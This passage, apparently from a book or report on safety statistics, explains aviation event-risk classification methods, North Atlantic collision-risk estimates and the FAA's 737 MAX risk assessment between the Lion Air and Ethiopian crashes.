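In *Operational Risk Assessment*, a presentation for the group, Nisula (2009) uses an invented event to illustrate the problem. An airliner carrying 110 people almost runs off the end of a runway because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes. The only damage is a few blown tires.

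One assessor might rate the severity of the blown tires, another the severity of a slow overrun with some injuries, and a third the severity of a crash that kills everyone. The likelihood is just as unclear, because it could mean the chance of the same maintenance error, another near-overrun or an actual overrun, on this type of aircraft or on any type. Two competent people can therefore choose different boxes even when they agree on what happened.

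Adding up the scores also gives frequent events too much weight. Suppose one kind of event happens once a year and another, equally severe, happens ten times a year. The frequent kind carries ten times the risk. But if assessors also give each frequent event a likelihood rating ten times as high, the yearly total for that kind is a hundred times as high.

The group's solution was to ignore the chance that an event would happen again. Its method, the Event Risk Classification, covers only the risk that the event would have become an accident that day, with the same aircraft, crew and weather. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is a similar measure for reactors, but the airline assessor chooses a box in a matrix instead of calculating a probability.

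### Two questions and sixteen boxes

The assessor first asks what accident the event would most credibly have become, and then how effective the remaining barriers were. Barriers that had already failed do not count. The answers lead to an index value:

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
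| One or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck, or exceptional skill that nobody trains for, prevented the accident. "Minimal" covers cases such as a warning just before an aircraft would have hit the ground. "Limited" means that the situation was abnormal but a considerable safety margin remained, and "effective" usually means that several good barriers remained.

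The near-overrun scores 500 because the most likely accident was a slow overrun with injuries but few or no deaths, and only luck had stopped the aircraft in time. That score is in the red zone, which calls for an immediate investigation.

*How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology* (Nisula, 2010) gives the example of a cigarette end found in an aircraft lavatory. There was no fire, but the assessor still has to imagine an accident. Nisula lists three: a small fire that injures a few passengers, toxic fumes that kill some passengers, and a fire that makes the aircraft uncontrollable.

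The group's guidance uses smoking in a lavatory as an example of an incident with effective barriers. The ban on smoking has failed, but the other barriers include the smoke detector, a fire-resistant waste container, a fire extinguisher and cabin materials that do not give off toxic fumes. If the assessor takes the loss of the aircraft as the most credible accident, the score is 50.

An assessor who instead thought a few minor injuries were the more credible outcome would score the event 2, which is 25 times lower. If the detector turned out to be broken, another assessor might call the barriers limited and score the event 102. The method makes these disagreements explicit but doesn't resolve them.

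The group also rescored a fuel spill example from a training course run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Fuel had covered an area of about 25 by 5 meters under an Airbus A310 that was ready to leave. The course rated the likelihood of a fire as remote and its severity as hazardous, and judged the risk acceptable if the airline took measures to reduce it. The spill scores 21 under the new method, a result that calls for further investigation. A fire could have caused a major accident, but there was little to ignite the fuel, and the cabin would have protected people for a while.

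ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes the method as simple and less subjective than an ordinary matrix. It also notes that nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, the working group no longer meets, and the method treats an accident as a simple chain of events. The group designed the method only for aviation.

### What the index values mean

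An airline can add up the index values of its events. In one of Nisula's charts, one airport has the largest number of badly flown approaches, another has the highest rate per landing, and a third has the highest total index. The third might have surroundings so dangerous that an overrun there would kill nearly everyone on board.

The total is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. Nisula says the group derived them "semi-scientifically" from insurance data, which showed that losses in the three classes of accident were roughly in the ratio 1:5:25. The ratio supports the differences between rows. The group also wanted roughly exponential scales in both directions and a difference of at least about a thousand between the lowest and highest values. These requirements are design choices and don't measure how often barriers fail.

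In each of the three rows where an accident is possible, an event with no effective barriers scores 50 times as much as one with effective barriers. If the scores were proportional to probabilities, and an aircraft saved only by luck had a 1 in 2 chance of crashing, a cigarette end that scores 50 would have a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the aircraft. An airline that found a hundred of them would expect to lose one aircraft. The true risk is surely far lower. The index is still usable for ranking the near-overrun above the cigarette end, but it gives no good reason to think that ten cigarette ends are as dangerous as one near-overrun.

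For questions about the future, the group designed a separate method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment, which does estimate a probability. In one example, a triggering event occurs once in 100,000 flights. The barriers fail to prevent a dangerous situation one time in ten, and the crew then fails to recover one time in ten:

0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000001, or 1 accident in 10 million flights.

The user compares the result with limits from aircraft design rules, which are 1 in 10 million for a major accident and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one.

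Like the event tree with two backups, this method understates the risk when barriers can fail for the same reason. Nisula describes a maintenance error that crosses the connections of an aircraft's flight controls. The mechanics' check has a 1 in 100 chance of missing it, and so does the pilots' check before takeoff. If the checks were independent, both would miss it one time in 10,000. But Nisula notes that they can share a cause of failure. For example, the mechanics and the pilots may both see that the controls move without checking the direction. If one in ten of the mechanics' failures has a cause that also defeats the pilots' check, both checks miss the error about one time in 900.

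### The European Risk Classification Scheme

European authorities use a more prescriptive version of the same idea. A 2014 regulation on reporting aviation events called for a common method of classifying their risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) set out that method, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has applied since 1 January 2021.

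The assessor first decides which type of accident the event could have become, choosing from ten "key risk areas" such as airborne collision or fire. The number of people who might have died then determines a letter. For an airborne collision, X means more than 100 possible deaths, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19 and I means one. E means minor harm, and A means no accident was likely.

A number from 0 to 9 then shows how much protection remained. The scheme has eight barriers, each with a fixed weight:

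| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| People noticing a danger and acting | 2 |
| Warning systems, if people obey them | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 |
| Low energy, for types of accident such as ground damage | 1 |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained. A total of 1 or 2 gives a score of 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives a score of 2, and so on. Zero means the accident happened.

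Suppose that two airliners, each with 150 passengers, come close to colliding because a controller has not noticed that their paths cross. The letter is X. The number depends on what saved them:

| What prevented the collision | Weights | Score | Value | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew obeyed a warning; late recovery and luck remained | 3 + 1 + 1 | X3 | 1,000 | Yellow |
| Crew obeyed a warning; only late recovery remained | 3 + 1 | X2 | 10,000 | Red |
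| No warning; a pilot swerved; luck remained | 1 + 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Luck alone | 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |

An assessor may count a barrier that is only assumed to have remained, and the scheme gives it the same weight as one known to have remained. In this example, assuming that luck remained as a barrier cuts the score to a tenth and changes its color. Yet the scheme gives the same score to an incident in which a pilot swerved in time and one in which neither crew saw the other.

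A near miss can have a higher value than an accident. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) gives an example from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, in which a vehicle badly damages an aircraft on the ground. The law counts that as an accident and a very close near miss in the air as only a serious incident, although the near miss was more dangerous. If the ground accident scores I0 and the near miss scores X1, their values are 10,000 and 100,000.

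### How European safety reviews use the scores

EASA began using the scheme before it became law. It classed 103 of the 114 airline accidents and serious incidents in 2017 as higher risk. That was the highest number of higher-risk events in any year from 2013 to 2017, although the total number of accidents and serious incidents had fallen from 125 in 2016. The higher-risk category does little to separate these events when it includes 90% of them, but they were already the most serious ones. The scheme should be more useful for sorting the much larger number of minor reports.

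EASA also added up the scores for each type of accident. For 2013–2017, the highest totals were for runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) and aircraft upsets (aircraft departing from normal flight). The key risk areas in EASA's 2025 review were aircraft upset, airborne collision and collisions on runways, according to AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025). The review covers 2024, when three fatal accidents killed three people. That is too few deaths to show which kind of accident threatens the most lives, which is a good reason to consider what other events could have led to.

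EASA also devotes a chapter to reporting rates and the use of the scheme. Reporting rates matter because a total score rises when people report more incidents, even if flying has not become more dangerous.

### Why the European score is not a probability either

Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation for ICAO, describes the sum of event risks under the ARMS method as the amount of risk an operation took in the past. It seems possible to read the European values similarly. An accident with more than 100 possible deaths scores 1,000,000 and an X3 event scores 1,000, as if one X3 event in a thousand would become an accident.

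The regulation gives no failure records to support that figure. It gives a warning system a weight of 3 whether the system fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand. The NRC's analysts do base such probabilities on failure records. The European values also combine danger with severity. An event worth 1,000 could be an X3 or a less deadly event that came closer to an accident, such as an M2.

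One could check the values against experience. If Europe had a hypothetical 50,000 airborne events rated X3 over some period, a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision in each would imply 50 collisions. If none occurred, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the true chance at about 6 in 100,000, and the scheme would have overstated the danger by a factor of at least 16. A real check would need consistent scoring over many years and nearly complete reporting.

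### Do minor incidents predict fatal accidents?

Many safety programs assume that minor accidents predict serious ones. The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American safety engineer who proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw this as a pyramid. If the ratios were fixed, an airline could estimate its risk of a fatal accident by counting minor accidents, and lower that risk by preventing them.

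European figures for 2007–2016, which Werfelman reports, show how much the ratios vary:

| Area | Fatal accidents | Nonfatal accidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore helicopters | 4 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Airports and ground handling | 7 | 475 | 90 | 13 |
| Air traffic management | 5 | 61 | 347 | 69 |

Offshore helicopter operations had about twenty times as many fatal accidents per serious incident as air traffic management. Airports and ground handling had five times as many nonfatal accidents as serious incidents, so their figures do not form the usual pyramid, in which less severe events are more common. Preventing a hundred collisions between baggage trucks and parked aircraft may save a lot of money without preventing any midair collisions. Incidents can still be informative about an accident if they share a causal path with it,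 but their total number is a poor guide to its likelihood.

Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, tested whether nonfatal events predict fatal ones by comparing major US airlines' rates of nonfatal events with their passengers' risk of death. The relationship was weak and negative, meaning that airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have a lower risk of passenger death.

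Fatal accidents are too rare to rank airlines reliably, so this does not show that incidents make an airline safer. If ten equally safe airlines averaged one fatal accident each over the period, by chance alone three or four would have none and two or three would have at least two. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.63, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, to be significant at the 5% level. The comparison is good evidence against using incident rates to choose an airline, but it can't rule out a moderate link.

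An airline's response to an incident could also weaken the link. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a statistical model to compare each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not affect the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

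If airlines fix the problems behind their most alarming near misses, those events may be followed by fewer accidents, even though they revealed a real danger. Repairs to nuclear plants affected the early reactor estimates in the same way. The finding also supports the ARMS group's insistence on imagining an accident even when an event was minor, such as a cigarette end in a lavatory, which an airline might otherwise record and ignore.

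### Why voluntary reports cannot give rates

All of these methods depend on someone reporting the event. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for. The number of reports it receives depends on three things:

reports = flights × events per flight × share of events reported

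Even if the number of flights is known, the number of events and the share of them that get reported are not. Suppose a million flights produce 500 reports. There may have been 1,000 events, half of them reported, or 10,000 events, with only 5% reported. The event rate is 1 per 1,000 flights in the first case and 1 per 100 in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the reports alone which is right. If there are 600 reports the next year, either flying has become more dangerous or people have become more willing to report. Tamuz therefore warns that changes in the number of reports are not a reliable sign of changes in safety.

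The share of events that pilots report also differs by type of event. A pilot who reports a possible violation of FAA rules gets limited immunity, which means the FAA can still act but will not suspend the pilot's certificate. Tamuz found that some reports are terse accounts of violations, such as flying at the wrong altitude, that pilots seem to have sent only to protect themselves. Pilots have no such incentive to report dangerous events that break no rule, though some do anyway. The system may therefore make violations look more common, relative to other dangers, than they are.

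To keep reports confidential, the system's staff delete the names of airlines. This encourages people to report, but it means nobody can calculate an airline's rate of events per flight. The staff sometimes call people back for details, but they do not investigate reports independently. A program that American Airlines set up with its pilots' union and the FAA avoids part of this problem by collecting reports within one company. The people running it can change that airline's procedures and training, but they may mistake a rare event for an isolated one because they cannot see similar events at other airlines.

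Compulsory reporting helps, as it does for US reactors. In Europe, people must report events that pose a significant risk to aviation safety and may report other hazards voluntarily (Poralla, 2026, *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*). But someone still has to notice the event and recognize that it is serious enough to require a report.

Automatic records are better for estimating rates because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose a radar system recorded 200 cases of aircraft coming too close, and crews or controllers reported 50 of them, or 25%. An analyst could use that percentage to correct the number of reports for that kind of event, but not for events that radar cannot detect, such as a misunderstood instruction.

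Voluntary reports are more useful for discovering dangers than for measuring them. NASA's analysts noticed reports that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. Even a few such reports were reason to question that distance, whatever share of the encounters pilots had reported. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

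## Collision risk estimated from height errors over the Atlantic

Over the North Atlantic, analysts use records of small errors to estimate how many fatal accidents per flight hour midair collisions will cause, whereas the values that airlines and European authorities give to incidents are not probabilities. Every year the analysts compare their estimate with a target level of safety, the highest accident rate that aviation authorities will accept.

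### Halving the gap between aircraft

Airliners measure their height by air pressure, and their altimeters become less accurate as the air gets thinner. In 1960 aviation authorities therefore doubled the vertical gap between aircraft above about 29,000 feet to 2,000 feet. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) notes that the choice of 29,000 feet was based more on how high aircraft could then fly than on data. The wide gap became expensive in the 1970s, when fuel prices rose sharply and traffic grew.

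Nobody could test a smaller vertical gap by waiting for collisions. The present target is at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from aircraft losing vertical separation. ICAO counts a collision as two accidents, so the target allows 2.5 collisions per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate was no higher would take 1.2 billion flight hours without a collision, which is about 500 years of North Atlantic traffic at its 2025 level.

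Reports of aircraft that had strayed from a neighboring track were also too rare to reveal even a severe change in collision risk, according to *Assessment of changes in collision risk of North Atlantic air traffic*.

According to ICAO's manual, early attempts to reduce the vertical gap between aircraft failed mainly because there was no clear way to assess the risk. Several countries began detailed studies in 1982, and in 1988 an ICAO panel concluded that a 1,000-foot gap was technically feasible. The North Atlantic was the first region to adopt it, on 27 March 1997.

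### The Reich model

The panel used a model that P. G. Reich had developed in the 1960s, when airlines and pilots disagreed about how far apart jets should fly over the Atlantic. In *An Aircraft Collision Model*, Machol (1975) describes how an analysis of the whole system settled that dispute by giving each side at least what it had asked for.

The Reich model treats each aircraft as a box and estimates how often two boxes will touch. For aircraft at neighboring levels, meaning assigned heights 1,000 feet apart, it has the same form as the basic precursor formula:

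fatal accidents per flight hour = N × Y × Z × K

| Factor | Meaning | Panel's value |
|---|---|---|
| N | How often an aircraft passes another at a neighboring level on the same route | 2.5 per flight hour |
| Y | Chance that the two overlap sideways as they pass | 0.058 |
| Z | Chance that height errors have closed the 1,000-foot gap | 1.7 in 100 million |
| K | Correction for the size and relative speed of the aircraft | 1.04 |

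Y depends on how accurately aircraft follow their route. The panel assumed that aircraft are 45 meters wide and that their sideways errors have a standard deviation of 550 meters, so Y = 45 ÷ (1.41 × 550) = 0.058.

K allows for aircraft that are already alongside or above each other and then drift together:

K = 1 + (length ÷ closing speed) × (sideways speed ÷ width + vertical speed ÷ height)

K is 1.04 for aircraft 148 feet long, 148 feet wide and 50 feet high that approach each other head-on at 940 knots while drifting at 4 knots sideways and 10 knots vertically. It is about 2.7 for aircraft flying in the same direction with a speed difference of 20 knots, because they stay close together for much longer.

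The four values multiply to about 2.6 accidents per billion flight hours. The panel had started from a target of 2.5, calculated how small Z had to be to meet it, and turned that limit into standards for altimeters and autopilots.

Under the formula, better navigation makes height errors more dangerous. If aircraft follow their routes twice as accurately, Y doubles, and so does the risk. Pilots can counteract this by choosing at random to fly along the center of the route, one nautical mile to its right, or two nautical miles to its right. If they divide evenly among the three lines, two aircraft going the same way share a line only a third of the time.

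ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2024) on the North Atlantic (NAT) describes a near miss in which a sideways offset helped. In November 2024 an aircraft climbed without permission and leveled off beside another on the same track. The other aircraft happened to be flying two miles to the right.

### How authorities chose the target

The countries that studied the smaller gap proposed targets from 1 to 10 accidents per billion flight hours. They usually took past worldwide accident rates, projected them to about 2000 assuming some improvement, and assigned a share of the total to vertical collisions. Some analysts instead adjusted the target until the expected time between collisions seemed acceptable.

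The panel settled on 2.5 for technical errors, those of altimeters and autopilots. North Atlantic planners thought mistakes by pilots and controllers deserved at least as much attention, so they set a target of 5 for all causes combined.

Such targets are partly judgments about what people will tolerate. An earlier British study, *An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems*, adopted an accident rate of 1 in 10 million.

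### Checking altimeters in flight

An altimeter error is hard to notice because the aircraft's transponder sends controllers the same wrong height that the crew sees. Monitoring agencies therefore use ground stations or portable satellite-navigation units to measure the true height of aircraft, and compare it with the height of the assigned level. If the altimeter is wrong by 245 feet or more, the agency asks the operator and its national authority to find out why.

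When the 1,000-foot vertical separation began, the North Atlantic program measured about 80% of the aircraft it expected to use the airspace. A study completed in 2024 found that aircraft kept their height about as well at up to 45,000 feet as below 41,000 feet. There was too little data to judge performance above 45,000 feet.

Technical errors now account for very little of the estimated collision risk in the ocean corridor between Europe and South America. ICAO's *SATMA Activities 2025* provisionally estimates that human error and other operational problems contribute 0.14 accidents per billion flight hours, and technical errors about a ten-thousandth of that.

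### From minutes at the wrong level to a collision rate

In the North Atlantic too, most of the vertical risk comes from aircraft that hold their height accurately at the wrong level. The rates in ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) work out to about 148 large height deviations in 2.39 million flight hours in 2025. Aircraft spent about 195 minutes in total, or 1.36 millionths of all flying time, at levels where controllers were not keeping other traffic away from them.

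A simplified calculation shows what this means for a billion flight hours:

1. Aircraft spend 1,360 hours at the wrong level.
2. If each passes another aircraft at that level once every four hours, there are 340 passings.
3. With the panel's value of 0.058 for Y, the aircraft overlap sideways in about 20 of these.
4. If aircraft at the same level overlap in height half the time, about 10 of the 20 are collisions.
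5. Ten collisions count as 20 fatal accidents.

ICAO's own estimate for 2025 is 22. The two figures are close only because of the assumed passing frequency. Assuming one passing every two hours would give 40. ICAO's analysts use recorded traffic from different parts of the ocean and include aircraft that climb or descend through other levels.

### Four times the target

ICAO also estimates the risk from aircraft straying sideways, with a separate target of 5. Both estimates are in fatal accidents per billion flight hours:

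| Year | Flight hours (millions) | Vertical estimate | Sideways estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.15 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 1.90 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| 2023 | 2.11 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| 2024 | 2.25 | 33.1 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 2.39 | 22.0 | 4.9 |

The 2025 estimate of vertical collision risk is more than four times the target. At that rate, the region would have a collision about every 38 years, compared with every 167 years at the target.

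There were no accidents in the airspace from 2021 to 2025, which is weak evidence about whether the estimates are accurate. If they were exactly right, the expected number of vertical collisions over the five years would be about 0.1, so there would be a 91% chance of none.

Poor coordination between control centers was the most common cause of the events that added to the risk in 2025. For example, one center might hand over an aircraft without telling the next about a change of level. Crews also misread or ignored instructions sent by data link, and some used the wrong procedure when avoiding bad weather.

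As with reactors, a few events account for much of the total risk. Two long deviations made up 44% of the 2025 risk. Without them, the vertical estimate would have been 12.4, still more than twice the target.

In 2024 the four longest deviations lasted 22, 24, 28 and 71 minutes. The estimated collision risk is 39.0 with all four included and 17.3 without them. The published estimate of 33.1 leaves out one of the four, which happened in the Bodø control area, for which the analysts had no traffic data. The 71-minute deviation contributed 15% of the 39.0. The other three lasted 74 minutes in total but contributed 40%, because they happened farther north, where the model assigns a higher risk to each minute at the wrong level.

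The model's other inputs also affect the trend. From 2023 to 2024, the share of flying time at unprotected levels fell by 12%, but the estimated vertical collision risk rose by 63%. ICAO attributes part of the rise to a yearly update of Y.

### Changes to flying and changes to the model

Controllers now ask crews to confirm their route by data link and to report the next two points on it. The most common factor in the events reported in 2025 was confusion between the route a crew had planned and the one controllers had cleared. In 90% of those cases, a controller prevented the deviation.

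Since 2024 several control centers have also stopped issuing a separate clearance for the ocean crossing. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026), a briefing by the region's safety group, lists this change as a response to the confusion over routes. But reported events rose by 38% in 2025, to 661, an increase ICAO attributes mainly to the new procedure. Reports in the Gander area, off Canada, had returned to normal by the second half of that year, and in July 2026 ICAO (2026) announced that the project team would disband.

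Other responses change how the risk is measured. ICAO (2025) reported that the safety group had adopted a combined estimate of vertical and sideways risk. The group is also reviewing whether the target is realistic for current operations. From 2026, a revised model will account better for traffic and give less weight to unusually long deviations.

ICAO says the revised model will fit modern surveillance better, which may be true. Satellites can now track most aircraft over the ocean, so a controller may be able to keep other aircraft away from one at the wrong level. But the analysts would need to show that a minute of a long deviation is less dangerous than a minute of a short one. Otherwise the estimate could fall even if the risk did not. To compare 2026 with earlier years, they would also have to recalculate the old estimates with the new model.

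### Why the method works better over an ocean

NRC analysts found 74 reactor precursors in ten years and often had to judge what a crew would have done next. The Atlantic analysts have about twice that many height deviations in a single year and can apply the same formula to nearly all of them. Aircraft mostly fly straight and level along known routes, so whether two collide depends on a few distances and speeds. The analysts use flight records to measure how much traffic there is and how often aircraft pass each other.

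Over land, controllers often move aircraft off the published routes, and according to ICAO's manual, route data alone cannot show how often these aircraft pass each other. There is no clear way to monitor risk on a large scale in complex airspace, according to *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories*. Monitoring is even harder near airports, where aircraft are turning, climbing and descending.

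### Errors too rare to measure

Z, the chance that height errors close the 1,000-foot gap between two aircraft, is too small to measure directly. Analysts instead measure ordinary errors, fit a curve to them and extend it to 1,000 feet, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve's tail.

Suppose two analysts agree that 2 in 1,000 height errors exceed 300 feet. One fits a bell curve, and the other fits a double exponential curve, which falls more slowly at large errors:

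| | Bell curve | Double exponential | ICAO's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors beyond 300 feet | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Errors beyond 500 feet | 0.26 in a million | 32 in a million | 3.5 in a million |
| Errors beyond 650 feet | 0.00002 in a million | 1.4 in a million | 0.16 in a million |
| Two aircraft losing their 1,000-foot gap (Z) | 0.000002 in a million | 0.013 in a million | 0.017 in a million |

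The two values of Z differ by a factor of about 6,000. Measurements could in principle resolve this difference, but confirming ICAO's limit for errors beyond 650 feet would take about 19 million independent measurements with no error that large.

The measurements are not independent, because a faulty altimeter stays faulty until someone repairs it. ICAO's limit for height errors between 950 and 1,050 feet is 1.7 hours in 100 million flight hours. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, this allows about half an hour of such errors a year across the fleet. One aircraft with a faulty altimeter could reach that total on a single flight.

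ICAO also allows analysts to leave a large error out of later estimates if they judge that its cause has been corrected. But as with the early reactor repairs, similar faults may remain elsewhere.

### Deviations nobody noticed

The tail of the altimeter error distribution matters less now that human mistakes dominate the estimate, but analysts can count those mistakes only if someone notices and reports them. The 2026 briefing mentions height deviations of 170 and 77 minutes that went undetected at the time. If analysts had missed one 170-minute deviation in 2025, the true time at unprotected levels would have been 87% higher than the recorded 195 minutes.

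Some of the rise in the vertical risk estimate since 2021 may come from better detection, with controllers and satellites catching deviations that nobody would have recorded before. According to ICAO's manual, reports also rarely include how long an aircraft stayed at the wrong level, so analysts make cautious assumptions, which can make the estimate too high.

### Collision-avoidance equipment

Airliners carry equipment that detects other aircraft's transponders and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision is likely. According to an ICAO conference paper, analysts must not count this equipment as reducing the risk when showing that an airspace meets its target. A reactor's CCDP does allow for such backups. If the equipment prevented nine in ten of the collisions in the model, the 2025 vertical estimate would fall from 22 to 2.2, well below the target.

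A collision over Senegal on 5 September 2015 shows why that assumption would be risky. A Boeing 737 and a small ambulance jet met head-on at 35,000 feet. The 737 lost part of a wingtip and landed safely, but the ambulance jet flew on for almost an hour and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. FlightGlobal reports that investigators focused on a difference of about 1,000 feet between the height the ambulance jet's crew had stated and the height its transponder had sent.

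Investigators believed there had been no collision warning. FlightGlobal reported that the 737's equipment was working correctly and that the reason for the missing warning was unclear. An accident summary, *H25B / B738, en-route, south eastern Senegal, 2015*, says that the investigation blamed the other jet's unrepaired altimeter problems. If so, one fault defeated both the vertical gap between the aircraft and the equipment meant to protect them when that gap failed.

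The same jet had flown at heights it was not cleared for on three flights in the months before the accident, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-8FB (WL) 3C-LLY, Saturday 5 September 2015*. On one of these precursor flights, controllers had to tell an oncoming Boeing 737 to descend.

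## The 737 MAX risk estimate between the two crashes

In December 2018, the FAA estimated how likely the Boeing 737 MAX was to crash again. The estimate depended on how often pilots would fail to cope with a particular fault, which nobody had measured. By contrast, analysts can measure most of the inputs to collision estimates for flights over the Atlantic.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent the flight computer a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by pushing the nose down.

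Boeing explained why this was hard to handle in slides from that November (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If a false reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot's correction. Pilots could stop MCAS with a cutout switch, but the same false reading could also set off a stall warning, make the controls heavier and bring up a message that the airspeed readings disagreed.

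On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to recover from such a dive. As FlightGlobal reported, the directive did not mention MCAS.

### From a faulty sensor to expected deaths

The FAA then ran its standard calculation for airliners with a known safety problem, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in a later draft, gives the formula for a fault that occurs at a constant rate:

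expected deaths = fault rate × hours flown per day × days × aircraft × chance of a crash × deaths per person on board × people on board

The first four factors give the number of faults, the fifth turns faults into crashes, and the last two turn crashes into deaths. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives several of the values that the FAA used. The others below are inferred from the FAA's results, assuming that each aircraft flies eight hours a day:

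| Factor | Value for the MAX |
|---|---|
| Fault rate | 1 per 270,000 flight hours (inferred) |
| Hours flown per day | 8 (assumed) |
| Time | 30 years |
| Aircraft | 4,800 |
| Chance that the crew fails to cope and the aircraft crashes | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths per person on board, including people on the ground | 1.05 |
| People on board | 180 (inferred) |

The design flaw was in every MAX, so it had no failure rate of its own. In such cases the handbook uses the rate of another event in the accident sequence, which here would be a false sensor reading.

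Under the handbook, analysts should use best estimates and avoid deliberately cautious ones. For example, if a fault has never occurred in n flight hours, the suggested rate is 0.693/n, which gives a 50% chance of seeing no faults in that time. This rate is less than a quarter of the 3/n upper limit.

### Fifteen crashes, or two deaths

The analysis, dated 3 December 2018, predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing never changed the software. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA must at least issue a directive if the result exceeds 0.02 crashes. The estimate for the MAX was 770 times that threshold.

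The prediction of 15 crashes, which later became notorious, covered 30 years of flying by 4,800 aircraft with no repair. It showed that Boeing had to fix the software, which the FAA had already decided. Whether the MAX could keep flying until the repair depended on a second calculation, which covers only that period and has a guideline of 3 expected deaths.

An FAA review board considered the case on 11 December. On its form, which is in the House hearing record, the board called the interim risk "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software. The copy is hard to read, but the figure appears to be 2.01 expected deaths, or about a 1% chance of a crash.

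Even that margin is hard to reconstruct. The lifetime estimate works out to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for a year), or about 0.02 deaths per aircraft-year. At that rate, 400 aircraft would reach 2.01 expected deaths in three months. But the House committee says the FAA expected the fix by July 2019, seven months away. Flying 400 unrepaired aircraft until then would give 4.7 expected deaths, above the guideline. The board may have expected many airlines to install the software sooner, or assumed fewer flying hours.

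Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision to committee staff, saying that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. A Boeing official had made the same argument to American Airlines pilots in November 2018 and predicted a software fix in about six weeks. In February 2019, Bahrami told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off".

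### How likely was a second crash?

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again pushed the nose down after a false sensor reading.

The December estimate implies a probability for this:

1. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet from about 240 to 387, an average of about 310.
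2. Over the 132 days between the crashes, 310 aircraft accumulate 112 aircraft-years.
3. At one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years, the expected number of crashes is 0.012.

The chance of a second crash in that time was therefore about 1.2%, or 1 in 84. It would have been only 1.7% even if all 387 aircraft had been flying for a full five months.

The risk seemed tolerable partly because the estimated crash rate was not extreme by ordinary standards. At four flights a day, it comes to 0.07 crashes per million flights. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives the previous 737 model's rate as 0.1 fatal crashes per million flights from all causes. The MAX's actual rate when it was grounded was roughly two per million.

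### One crew in a hundred

If one fault in a hundred leads to a crash, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 faults. Spread over the fleet's life, those faults would average 1.2 in the 112 aircraft-years between the accidents. The FAA's own figures therefore implied that another false activation should be expected in those months, but that the crew would probably recover.

The results change in proportion to the share of crews who fail:

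| Share of crews who fail | Expected deaths before the fix (guideline 3) | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 15 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 4 | 31 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 20 | 154 | 11% |
| 25% | 50 | 385 | 26% |
| 50% | 100 | 770 | 45% |

The interim risk reaches the guideline when 1.5% of crews fail. To justify continued flight under this method, the FAA therefore needed to know that the true failure rate was 1% rather than 2%. Telling those rates apart for a rare emergency takes a great deal of data.

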